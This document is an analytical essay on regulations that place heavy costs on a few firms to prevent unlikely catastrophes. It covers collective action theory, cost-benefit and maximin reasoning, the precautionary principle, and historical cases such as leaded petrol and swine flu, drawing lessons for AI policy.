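# Regulation that imposes heavy costs on a few firms to prevent unlikely catastrophes: the historical cases and what they imply for AI policy

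## The pattern: a few firms pay, everyone is a little safer

In July 2008 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines and aircraft makers to make the fuel tanks of large passenger jets less likely to explode. The work would cost about $1 billion and cover some 5,000 aircraft, about 2,700 of them already in service. The FAA estimated in *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) that the rule would prevent one or two accidents over 35 years.

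Governments have made many rules that impose a *concentrated cost* on a small number of companies, each of which loses enough to make fighting the rule worthwhile. Everyone else gets a *diffuse benefit*, spread over so many people that each gains too little to campaign for it. These rules guard against a *low-probability catastrophe*, an event that is unlikely in any one year but whose harm would be very large or irreversible. Writers differ on how large the harm must be. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reserves the word "catastrophic" for threats that could kill tens of millions of people or more. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, apply it to any hazard that takes many lives in a large population or destroys a great deal of property. Most of the rules guard against catastrophes only in this wider sense.

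Phillips-Robins imagines a policymaker who faces a new technology, such as artificial intelligence, that some experts consider a catastrophic risk while others doubt that disaster is even possible. She can do nothing, set safety limits or ban it. A handful of companies, which recent laws call frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and would pay most of the cost of any limits she set. She will naturally look among these old rules for a precedent, a past decision that gives a reason for deciding the present case the same way.

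### Why the few organise and the many do not

Suppose five companies run a certain type of chemical plant in a country of 100 million people. A proposed safety rule would cost each company $200 million, or $1 billion in all, and would remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Each resident's yearly chance of dying would fall by one in ten million, which regulators would value at about a dollar a year.

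Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the companies will probably get a hearing and the residents will not, an argument he restated in *collective action* (2008), an entry in an economics dictionary. When a group wins something from government, even members who did nothing to win it benefit. A farmer who would gain from a tariff gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the farmers' organisation, and his dues alone will almost never decide whether the tariff passes, so he keeps his money. The temptation to leave the work to others grows with the size of the group. One of two identical firms collects half of what its own lobbying wins for the industry, while one of a million members collects a millionth. In the invented case, a company that spent $10 million and defeated the rule alone would still be $190 million better off, even if its four rivals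 paid nothing. A resident, who gains only a dollar a year from the rule, would not give up an afternoon to defend it.

Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson argues that they do it through *selective incentives*, which are rewards only for people who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and doctors' associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. Consumers and taxpayers have few such incentives to offer one another. The people protected by a rule against a rare accident find it even harder to organise, because nobody knows which of them the accident would have killed.

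Group size by itself may matter less than Olson thought. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) models groups that compete for a prize and whose members find each additional unit of effort more burdensome than the last. If *v(a)* is the burden on a member of giving an amount of effort *a*, the result depends on the elasticity *a·v″(a)/v′(a)*, the percentage by which the burden of one more unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1 or more, as it is when the burden grows with the square of effort, the larger group is more likely to win even when its members must divide the prize. If it is lower, the larger group can still do better provided enough of the prize is indivisible. Safety from a disaster is almost entirely indivisible, since one resident's protection takes nothing from another's.

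That is a serious correction, but it helps the residents less than it seems to. Esteban and Ray observe that their condition fits groups that lobby with time better than groups that lobby with money. They also assume that the first small amount of effort is no burden. But each resident has only a dollar a year at stake, and even finding out that the rule exists takes more effort than that is worth.

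The political scientist James Q. Wilson considered both who pays for regulation and who gains from it. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sets out the four kinds of politics that result. The examples in the table are simple illustrations.

| | A few gain | Many gain a little each |
|---|---|---|
| A few pay | Interest group politics: employers against unions over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: the fuel tank rule |
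| Many pay a little each | Client politics: a tariff that protects one industry | Majoritarian politics: national defence out of general taxes |

The fuel tank rule sits in the top right-hand cell, where the losers have organised and the winners have not. Such a rule needs a political entrepreneur, who takes up the cause of the unorganised and makes it dangerous for legislators to ignore them. Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), borrows an account of how the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader did this. Organising consumers was close to impossible, so Nader instead labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer. The press spread the labels, and candidates used them against sitting members. After he had roused the public a few times, the threat of doing so again was enough. Environmental groups copied the method with the "Dirty Dozen", a list of the legislators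 with the worst records.

Melnick argues that a strict reading of Olson implies most American environmental law could never have passed, yet Congress passed it. Some economists answer that industry must secretly have wanted the laws. Occasionally part of industry did. When Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1990, companies that made ethanol and methanol sided with environmentalists to win a section promoting cleaner fuels. The economist Bruce Yandle named such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that favour a ban on Sunday drinking. But Melnick argues that the bootleggers are usually the junior partners, who neither start the policy nor keep it alive once the Baptists lose their influence. He judges Olson's theory "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete", which seems fair, since it explains why rules of this kind are hard to pass but is a poor guide to which ones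 will.

DeLong credits the legal scholar Peter Schuck with pointing out that Wilson's table omits a common situation, in which nobody knows in advance who will pay and who will gain. With a rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, the companies can estimate what it will cost them, but the public cannot tell whether it will ever benefit.

### Why rarity makes it harder

Campaigners against an accident that has never happened have no visible harm to point to, as campaigners against smog do, and they still won't have any if the rule works. Voters see what the rule costs but not the disaster it was meant to prevent, which probably wouldn't have happened anyway. In the invented case, a government that rejected the rule would have a 97 percent chance of getting through the next 30 years without an accident, looking prudent the whole time. Phillips-Robins reports that political scientists conclude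 a rational leader will leave the problem to a successor, because voters don't reward spending today to prevent a disaster half a century away.

Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar at Duke University, calls this the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the more familiar tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, by each taking a little too much. Wiener (2005), reviewing Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* and Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, points out that societies often avert this kind of ruin. Scarcity becomes apparent gradually, prices rise, and people build institutions in response, even in large countries and where Olson's theory predicts failure. A rare catastrophe may arrive suddenly, without such signals, leaving little or no chance to respond.

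Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, names three sources of the neglect. People judge how likely a thing is by how easily they can recall examples, and an unprecedented disaster has none (the "unavailability heuristic"). Their concern does not keep pace with the number of victims ("mass numbing"). The threat of punishment also deters companies too little ("underdeterrence"), because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and a large enough disaster might leave no working courts in which to sue it. Wiener argues that the best case for acting early rests more on the inability to learn from experience than on uncertainty, since a society can be quite unsure about a common hazard and still correct its mistakes as they show up. He also expects experts to be more alarmed than the public, the reverse of the usual pattern.

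Elections also weaken politicians' incentive to prevent catastrophes. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, notes that most of the people whom a global catastrophe would harm cannot vote on preventing it, because they live abroad or have not been born. Small yearly risks also add up over periods far longer than any politician plans for. A one-in-a-million yearly risk of an asteroid strike comes to roughly 5 percent over 50,000 years. American administrative law also favors inaction, because an agency that issues a rule must gather data, give reasons and defend itself in court, while an agency that does nothing has to do very little of this.

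Still, people don't neglect every unlikely catastrophe. Livermore concedes that they overestimate risks that are vivid or that they dread, and that films supply some of the vividness. Wilson found federal officials preoccupied with avoiding a particular sort of catastrophe. An official at the Food and Drug Administration, for example, feared approving another thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects, far more than the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. People fear the disasters they can picture, so Wiener's claim is most convincing for dangers with no memorable predecessor and less convincing for air crashes.

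### The arithmetic

If attention is such a poor guide, numbers might do better. The basic measure is *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In the invented case, each year has a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and otherwise has none, so the expected toll is 10 deaths a year. The actual toll in any year would be either zero, which is far more likely, or 10,000.

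To compare lives saved with money spent, regulators use the *value of a statistical life*, the sum they assign to preventing one expected death. They estimate it from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Viscusi and Zeckhauser put the American figure at about $9 million; Wiener, writing seven years earlier, gave the government's figure as $7 million. The figure is a guide to how much to spend on prevention. It isn't meant as compensation because, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser note, no amount of money can compensate a person for their own death. If we round the figure to $10 million, the rule in the invented case is worth $100 million a year.

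However, the companies pay now, and the benefits arrive over decades. *Present value* is what a future sum is worth today after a yearly discount. At a discount rate *r*, a sum *S* due in *t* years has a present value of *S/(1+r)^t*, so $100 million due in 30 years is worth about $41 million today at 3 percent. If the plants run for 30 years, the total benefits have a present value of $1.96 billion at 3 percent and $1.24 billion at 7 percent. Both exceed the $1 billion cost, so the rule passes. Over longer periods, the choice of rate can decide whether a rule passes, and Livermore warns that discounting may give almost no weight to even an extreme harm if it is far enough in the future.

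If the yearly chance of the accident is instead 1 in 10,000, the benefit at 3 percent drops to $196 million, far below the rule's cost. The rule repays its cost only if the chance is at least about 1 in 2,000, which is the kind of threshold that break-even analysis is used to find. Thirty years without an accident would not show which side of that threshold the true chance is on, because such a record has a probability of 97 percent if the chance is 1 in 1,000 and 99.7 percent if it is 1 in 10,000.

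The holder of a lottery ticket knows the odds exactly, and an insurer with decades of crash reports knows the odds of a crash well enough. But sometimes no one can give defensible probabilities to the outcomes at all, which is called *Knightian uncertainty* after the economist Frank Knight. Phillips-Robins calls it "deep uncertainty" and quotes John Maynard Keynes's examples from 1937, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years later. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King put pandemics and nuclear annihilation in the same class.

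Milton Friedman thought the distinction invalid, because people behave as though they had assigned probabilities whether they admit it or not. Phillips-Robins agrees, noting that a pedestrian who refuses to bet on the traffic still has to decide whether to cross. This is hard to dispute as a point about choice, but the way people act isn't evidence of the actual probability. A regulator who accepts the other figures in the invented case but rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below 1 in 2,000, whether or not it is.

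### When a past rule counts as a precedent

Anyone who cites an old rule in support of a new one has to show that the old rule was of this kind, that it was justified, and that the new case is like it, but people often argue only the third point.

Many famous regulations don't fit this pattern. In 1977 Congress in effect required power stations to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from their smoke. The smoke did damage every day, so the rule wasn't meant to prevent an unlikely catastrophe. It also had organised support. Melnick recounts that eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and their miners allied themselves with environmentalists to get it passed.

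It is harder to establish whether a rule was justified. The fact that a legislature passed it is little evidence, since on the account Melnick cites, the scrubber requirement was worse for both the economy and the environment than obvious alternatives. A long period without a catastrophe is also weak evidence, because a catastrophe was unlikely even without the rule. Wiener gives a fairer test in the 2005 review. He writes that what matters before the event is whether the low probability multiplied by the catastrophic impact, plus something for risk aversion, justifies the cost of prevention. A rule should therefore be judged first on the figures that regulators and companies had when they decided, and later evidence used to check how good their forecasts were.

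A past rule is a useful precedent for a new one only if they share the features that justified the past rule. If a rule was worth its cost because engineers could count earlier accidents and buy equipment that worked, it lends little support to a rule against a danger with no record of accidents and no known remedy, even if the politics are similar.

There are three competing views of what past rules of this kind show. The first is that a grave enough danger justifies the cost of a rule even before anyone has proved the danger exists. Defenders of this view appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of principles that allow or require action before proof. Some also appeal to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis would instead compare a rule's total expected costs and benefits in money, even for catastrophes. A more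 sceptical group argues that precaution can itself cause harm, because reducing one danger can increase another, which is called a risk-risk trade-off. Wiener's example is an attempt to deflect an asteroid that breaks it into more pieces and makes them more likely to hit. The three groups disagree about whether anyone can defensibly estimate the probability of disaster, whether irreversible harm deserves more weight than its expected value gives it, and how much weight to give the dangers that a rule itself creates.

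## The view that grave dangers justify the cost before proof

Regulators once disregarded the chance that asbestos damaged people's lungs, because nobody had proved the connection. When the proof came, it was too late for many who had breathed the dust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives cases like this as a main motive for the precautionary principle, often summed up as "better safe than sorry".

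The precautionary principle has many versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference wrote a stronger version, which called for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A government can comply with the Rio version and still do nothing if it has some reason other than uncertainty, while the Wingspread version requires it to act.

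Some versions of the precautionary principle apply only to catastrophes. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, notes that even Cass Sunstein, a Harvard legal scholar who criticizes the principle, has proposed several such versions, some stricter than others. A mild one would have governments pay somewhat more than the expected loss from a catastrophe to avoid it. A strict one, as Sunstein (2024) describes it in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

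### The argument

For a rule that imposes a concentrated cost, the argument has four premises:

1. The harm would be vast or impossible to undo.
2. Nobody can give a defensible figure for its probability.
3. By the time anyone has proof, it may be too late to prevent the harm.
4. The firms' loss, though large, has a limit.

If all four are true, the argument goes, the government should impose the rule now.

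The premise about harm rests on the difference between imposing a needless rule and wrongly rejecting a needed one. A legislature can repeal a rule it finds needless, and the firms lose what they spent in the meantime. It can also pass a rule it was wrong to reject, but that does nothing for the people who have already died.

People can hold this view without believing that disaster is likely, as long as they believe that nobody knows how likely it is. Farber uses *fat tails* to explain one reason the probability is hard to know. On a bell curve, an outcome six standard deviations from the average is about a million times rarer than one three standard deviations away. Systems whose parts feed back on one another, as a microphone and a loudspeaker do, often follow something closer to a power law, which has a fat tail. The probability of an event of size *x* is then proportional to *x^(−k)*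 for some fixed *k*. If *k* is 2, an event twice as large is only four times rarer. Regulators have to estimate *k* to judge how likely the largest events are, but those events are so rare that the data seldom include any. Farber also cites the economist Martin Weitzman's result that people who cannot estimate the tail precisely have to act as though it were fat, even if it is actually thin.

Experts will usually give a probability if pressed. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, who thought that a political scientist could be persuaded to estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the estimate. Refusing to act without a probability also has drawbacks. Farber reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not quantify the risk of terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities, so it left them out of its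 environmental reviews, which in practice meant counting the risk as zero.

Waiting is sometimes sensible because research can turn an unknown probability into a known one. Until 2023, American guidance told regulators to consider putting off a decision when data were missing, but warned that delay also has costs. Ideally, an agency would compare the costs and benefits of waiting, but Sunstein points out that the lack of information that makes waiting attractive also prevents this comparison.

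The premise about the firms' loss is the easiest one to accept too quickly. If five chemical companies pay $200 million each, their loss is limited to that amount. But if a rule keeps a useful product off the market, the people who would have bought it also lose, and nobody may know how much. In Sunstein's example, strict rules on genetically modified food might deprive some of the world's poorest people of a cheap source of nutrition. The premise is therefore most reliable for rules that add equipment or inspections to an activity that otherwise continues as before, and least reliable for bans.

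### Maximin

Suppose a regulator accepts all this and still has to decide whether to impose the $1 billion rule on the five companies. The accident's 10,000 deaths would count as a loss of $100 billion. Assume the rule would certainly prevent the accident, but the regulator has no idea how likely the accident is without the rule.

| | No accident was coming | An accident was coming | Worst outcome |
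|---|---|---|---|
| Impose the rule | −$1 billion | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |
| Reject the rule | $0 | −$100 billion | −$100 billion |

A regulator who follows maximin looks only at the last column and imposes the rule. Maximin requires no probabilities or sums of money, only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst.

The obvious objection to maximin is that it ignores probabilities, even when they matter enormously. The regulator would impose the same rule if the chance of an accident were one in a billion. Maximin also largely ignores the cost of the rule, which the regulator would still impose at $99 billion. In an example from Sunstein, maximin would require banning a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits, because at worst it would bring a net loss of $10 million.

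In a more technical version of the objection, economists argue that only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose by maximin. Sunstein considers this a mistake because it assumes probabilities that the chooser doesn't have. The objection works only if, as Friedman thought, Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist.

That answers the economists, but it helps only where uncertainty is complete, which Sunstein concedes is "pretty rare". More often, regulators can put bounds on a probability, and then break-even analysis may be enough. For the five companies, the break-even chance was about 1 in 2,000 a year. The rule passes if experts agree that the chance is between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000, and fails if they put it between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000. The regulator needs another way to decide only when the experts' range includes the break-even chance.

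Another defence doesn't depend on ignorance. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that people may reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the exact odds. Buyers of home insurance do this when they pay more than their expected loss from fire. But there is a limit to what they will pay, so this defence supports leaning towards caution rather than pure maximin.

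Sunstein himself is mostly against the rule. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", because it is likely to leave people worse off. He then gives four conditions under which it becomes attractive:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is highly improbable but so bad that its expected value may still justify preventing it.
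- The probabilities have a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities at all.

If either of the first two conditions holds, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour the rule, so maximin adds little. Maximin makes a real difference under fat tails or Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein warns against using it in those cases if removing the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. Some technologies offer a small or unknown chance of what he calls "miracles", which maximin ignores.

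His later article explains how maximin can go wrong. A society might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser dangers, some of them 90 percent likely, each of which is expensive to remove. If it follows maximin, it will start with the catastrophes and may run out of money before it reaches any of the likely harms. The table above doesn't show this problem because it includes only one danger. An agency that applied maximin to each proposed rule separately could bankrupt the country through decisions that each seemed defensible.

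Sunstein ends up favoring precaution more than his warning suggests. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule doesn't cost a great deal. He also considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, and he accepts that this may lead to too many precautions.

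### Gardiner's version

In a 2006 paper that Sunstein quotes at length, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when maximin is reasonable. He begins with a choice between one option that leads either to $100 or to being shot, and another that leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Most people who had no idea of the odds would choose the second option and give up the chance of an extra $50.

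Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin to defend a theory of justice. Rawls considered it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic. He called the result the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle and argued that climate change satisfied it because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy.

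Sunstein first objects that the principle risks being trivial. People should obviously take a precaution if they care little about what they would give up, but governments seldom argue over such precautions. He doubts that even climate change meets this condition, since rapid cuts in emissions would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty.

The complaint has less force against a rule whose cost falls on a few firms. A billion dollars comes to $10 for each resident of a country of 100 million, and a government acting for all of them might well care little about that compared with 10,000 deaths. The companies care a great deal, but the condition concerns the decision-maker, which is the government. It doesn't settle whether it is fair to make five companies pay for everyone's safety, which is a different question from whether the safety is worth having.

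The requirement that outcomes be realistic prevents people from justifying any rule they like by inventing a sufficiently awful disaster. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that Henry Shue, another philosopher, calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement". But a regulator who dismisses a disaster as unrealistic has judged its probability to be very low, which is the kind of judgment regulators were supposed to be unable to make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by David Resnik, who separates plausibility from probability. On his account, a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a close analogy with a known danger or a good fit with established theory, even if it is very unlikely. This standard works for screening out fantasies, but it doesn't help much when experts disagree about whether the scientific arguments are any good.

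Gardiner also thought that genetically modified crops met his conditions, and Elster had applied maximin to nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein says that both examples now look badly out of date. Philosophers and regulators can set out careful conditions and still misjudge which dangers meet them.

Farber proposes a less drastic alternative, the *α-precautionary principle*. For each option, the decision-maker identifies the best and worst cases that are plausible enough to consider, gives the worst a weight of α and the best a weight of 1 − α, and then compares the totals. If α is 1, this is maximin. For the five companies, rejecting the rule scores −100α (in billions of dollars) and imposing it scores −1, so anyone who gives the worst case a weight above 1 percent will impose it. Suppose the rule would also keep the companies from using a new process that might be worth $50 billion to the public.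 Rejecting the rule then scores 50(1 − α) − 100α, and only someone with an α above about a third will impose it. Farber thinks the method supports strong precautions on climate change and weaker ones on nanotechnology, where the possible benefits are greater. The method doesn't specify α, which Farber considers a merit because it leaves officials to make the value judgment openly instead of burying it in a technical model.

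### *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*

American courts have accepted much of the argument against waiting for proof. In 1970 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, with lead in mind. About 90 percent of American petrol contained lead, which raised the fuel's octane rating, and cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous at high doses, but people also took it in from food, and some children from old paint, and nobody could tell where the lead in a person's blood had come from. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

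Ethyl, Du Pont and other companies sued and at first won. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), the judges who struck the rule down reasoned that the agency had to show that lead from cars caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population, and that it had not done so. The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and restored the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

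Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it, so a law against danger allows action before any harm has occurred. Ethyl argued as a fallback that the harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected this, holding that danger depends on both probability and severity and that "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can therefore count as endangerment. He relied on a decision from the year before, in which another appeals court ordered the Reserve Mining Company to stop discharging asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior. The theory that drinking the water caused cancer was respectable but unproved. Because the risk was somewhat remote, that court gave the company a reasonable time to stop, much as the EPA gave refiners five years.

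People who want action before proof often find the decision useful, but Wright's reasoning is close to expected value, with rough judgments in place of figures, and is not maximin. He wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". If a 1-in-100 chance of killing 100 people is enough, then so is a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 10,000, and the expected toll is one death in both cases. The judges were also interpreting a particular phrase in the Act, and another part of the same Act, on national air quality standards, required evidence of an actual adverse effect before the agency could begin.

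Lead also differed from a rare accident because millions of people breathed it every day and the EPA had studies, though disputed ones, to draw on. The EPA found the risk "significant", and the court thought that risk considerably more certain than the one in the Lake Superior case. The ruling is therefore good authority for acting on incomplete evidence, but much weaker authority for acting with hardly any.

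### Ignored warnings and false alarms

The fullest historical case for precaution comes from the European Environment Agency, an EU body. In 2001 it published 14 case studies, including asbestos, mad cow disease and the collapse of fisheries. A second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and a pesticide that made male workers sterile. The first volume concluded that people had ignored both early warnings and "loud and late" ones.

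In most of these cases the warning proved right, and the editors knew that when they chose them. To limit hindsight, they asked contributors to judge each decision by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. That makes the verdicts fairer, but it doesn't make the sample more representative. To learn how often a warning deserves action, one would have to collect all the warnings that looked equally credible at the time and count how many came true.

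The second volume partly addresses this by looking for false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics had alleged needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists later had high confidence (at least 67 percent) that the suspected risk was not real. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which a 1996 federal assessment found had damaged spruce and fir forests in the eastern mountains. In another third, the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that governments had never acted on, cases in which critics had considered only one of several harms, or trade-offs between one risk and another.

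In the four false alarms that remained, American officials required warning labels on saccharin, delayed the irradiation of food, planned extra corn planting against a blight that did not return, and began vaccinating the whole country against swine flu. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

Their count does not support so strong a conclusion. The Scientific Alliance, a campaigning group critical of the precautionary principle, objected in a commentary on the Cambridge Network website that the confidence threshold is subjective and that the count left mobile phones and genetically modified crops among the unsettled cases. A bigger problem is that 4 out of 88 is not a rate of false alarms, because the 88 are regulations and scares that somebody had complained about, and nobody knows how many precautionary rules there were in all. The method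 is also nearly useless for low-probability catastrophes, since even a long period without one is weak evidence that the danger was imaginary.

Acting on a false alarm is not necessarily a bad decision, as the 1976 swine flu scare shows. Early that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, some with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Scientists believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccines, and 40 million people received one. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme caused some deaths.

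The pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a repeat, about a 3.5 percent chance of one would have justified spending $135 million, before counting any harm from the vaccine. Given what officials knew, paying for the vaccine was easy to defend, but going straight to mass vaccination was harder to justify. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the head of the Center for Disease Control feared that distribution would then take too long.

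*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) focuses less on whether past warnings proved right than on who asked for more evidence. Drawing on *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, it argues that industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all promoted doubtful science and then said the evidence was too weak to act on. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

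These four disputes have the same weakness as the European agency's cases, because in all of them the danger was real. Hansen and Tickner's list includes a reported link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, and people who wanted more evidence for that link were right. The history does show that a threatened industry will ask for more proof whether or not the danger exists. A regulator should therefore infer almost nothing about the danger from such requests.

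Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, from *process* rules, which set the procedures developers must follow. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, such as requirements to register powerful systems, assess their risks and report incidents, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Some critics object that reporting will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that it will do so only if the information persuades policymakers.

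This is the easiest form of the view to defend, because the firms lose little and nobody has to give up the technology. But registering a dangerous system does not make it safe. Process rules prevent a catastrophe only if a warning sign appears and somebody acts on it in time, and Wiener worried that rare catastrophes may give no warning.

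## The view that costs and benefits should be weighed as usual

Defenders of ordinary cost-benefit analysis agree that a government should often pay to prevent a disaster that nobody has proved is coming. They argue that this requires no special principle, because multiplying a harm by its probability gives a large expected loss if the harm is large enough, even when the probability is small. A 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a million deaths has an expected toll of ten deaths a year, the same as the chemical plants in the invented case.

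A regulator can also use the same calculation to decide when a rule costs too much. The rule for the five chemical companies was worth $1.96 billion at a 3 percent discount rate. A regulator who weighs costs and benefits would impose it at a cost of $1 billion and drop it at $3 billion, while one who followed maximin would still impose it at $99 billion. The method is not biased for or against regulation. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) agree on this point with Richard Revesz, who ran that review under President Biden. Weighing costs and benefits supported action on ozone in a 1987 White House memo, and it counted against the fuel tank rule, whose measured benefits were less than its cost.

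Phillips-Robins prefers cost-benefit analysis to the precautionary principle even for the worst catastrophes. He thinks the principle lacks a theoretical justification and gives officials too little guidance, and he doubts that anything could now displace cost-benefit analysis because it is so entrenched in American government. Against people who refuse to put a number on a disaster, he cites the *Dutch book* argument. Suppose a man will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an accident happens this year, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. He pays $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1. He can avoid such losses only if his probabilities add up to one. The argument gives officials a good reason to keep their probabilities consistent, but consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

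### Break-even analysis

Officials can often avoid naming the probability of a disaster by asking how far a rule would have to lower it:

*required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ loss averted*

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that figure, a prevention programme that costs $32 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points ($32 billion ÷ $16 trillion = 0.002). Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly probability is roughly 1 percent, and the programme would have to prevent one in five. Shulman and Thornley think it easily could, and the measures they have in mind would cost less than $32 billion a year.

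Virologists can usefully argue about whether vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment and safer laboratories would stop one pandemic in five, though the answer is still a matter of judgment. The formula also shows when a programme cannot be worth its cost. If the yearly chance of such a pandemic were only 0.1 percent, a $32 billion programme could not pay for itself even if it prevented every one.

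### Spending more for the people alive today

Longtermists are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future should go well. Many of them want governments to prevent catastrophes because extinction would keep an enormous number of future people from ever living. In a volume on longtermism, Shulman and Thornley object that a government that accepted this argument would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and that voters would vote it out. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only present citizens, justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than the United States does.

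They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent a decade if it is spread evenly. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine of the world's people, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

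Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures, including a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a US population of 330 million, that would save 181,500 lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, for a total benefit of $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefit is still $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. With what they consider more realistic figures, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than twenty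 times the costs.

Most of these assumptions make their conclusion harder to reach, which makes it difficult to dismiss. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or one-thirtieth of the total risk. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, however, the package has to remove a third of the risk to break even, which is much harder to believe. The weakest figure is the 0.1-percentage-point cut itself. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which makes the claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it.

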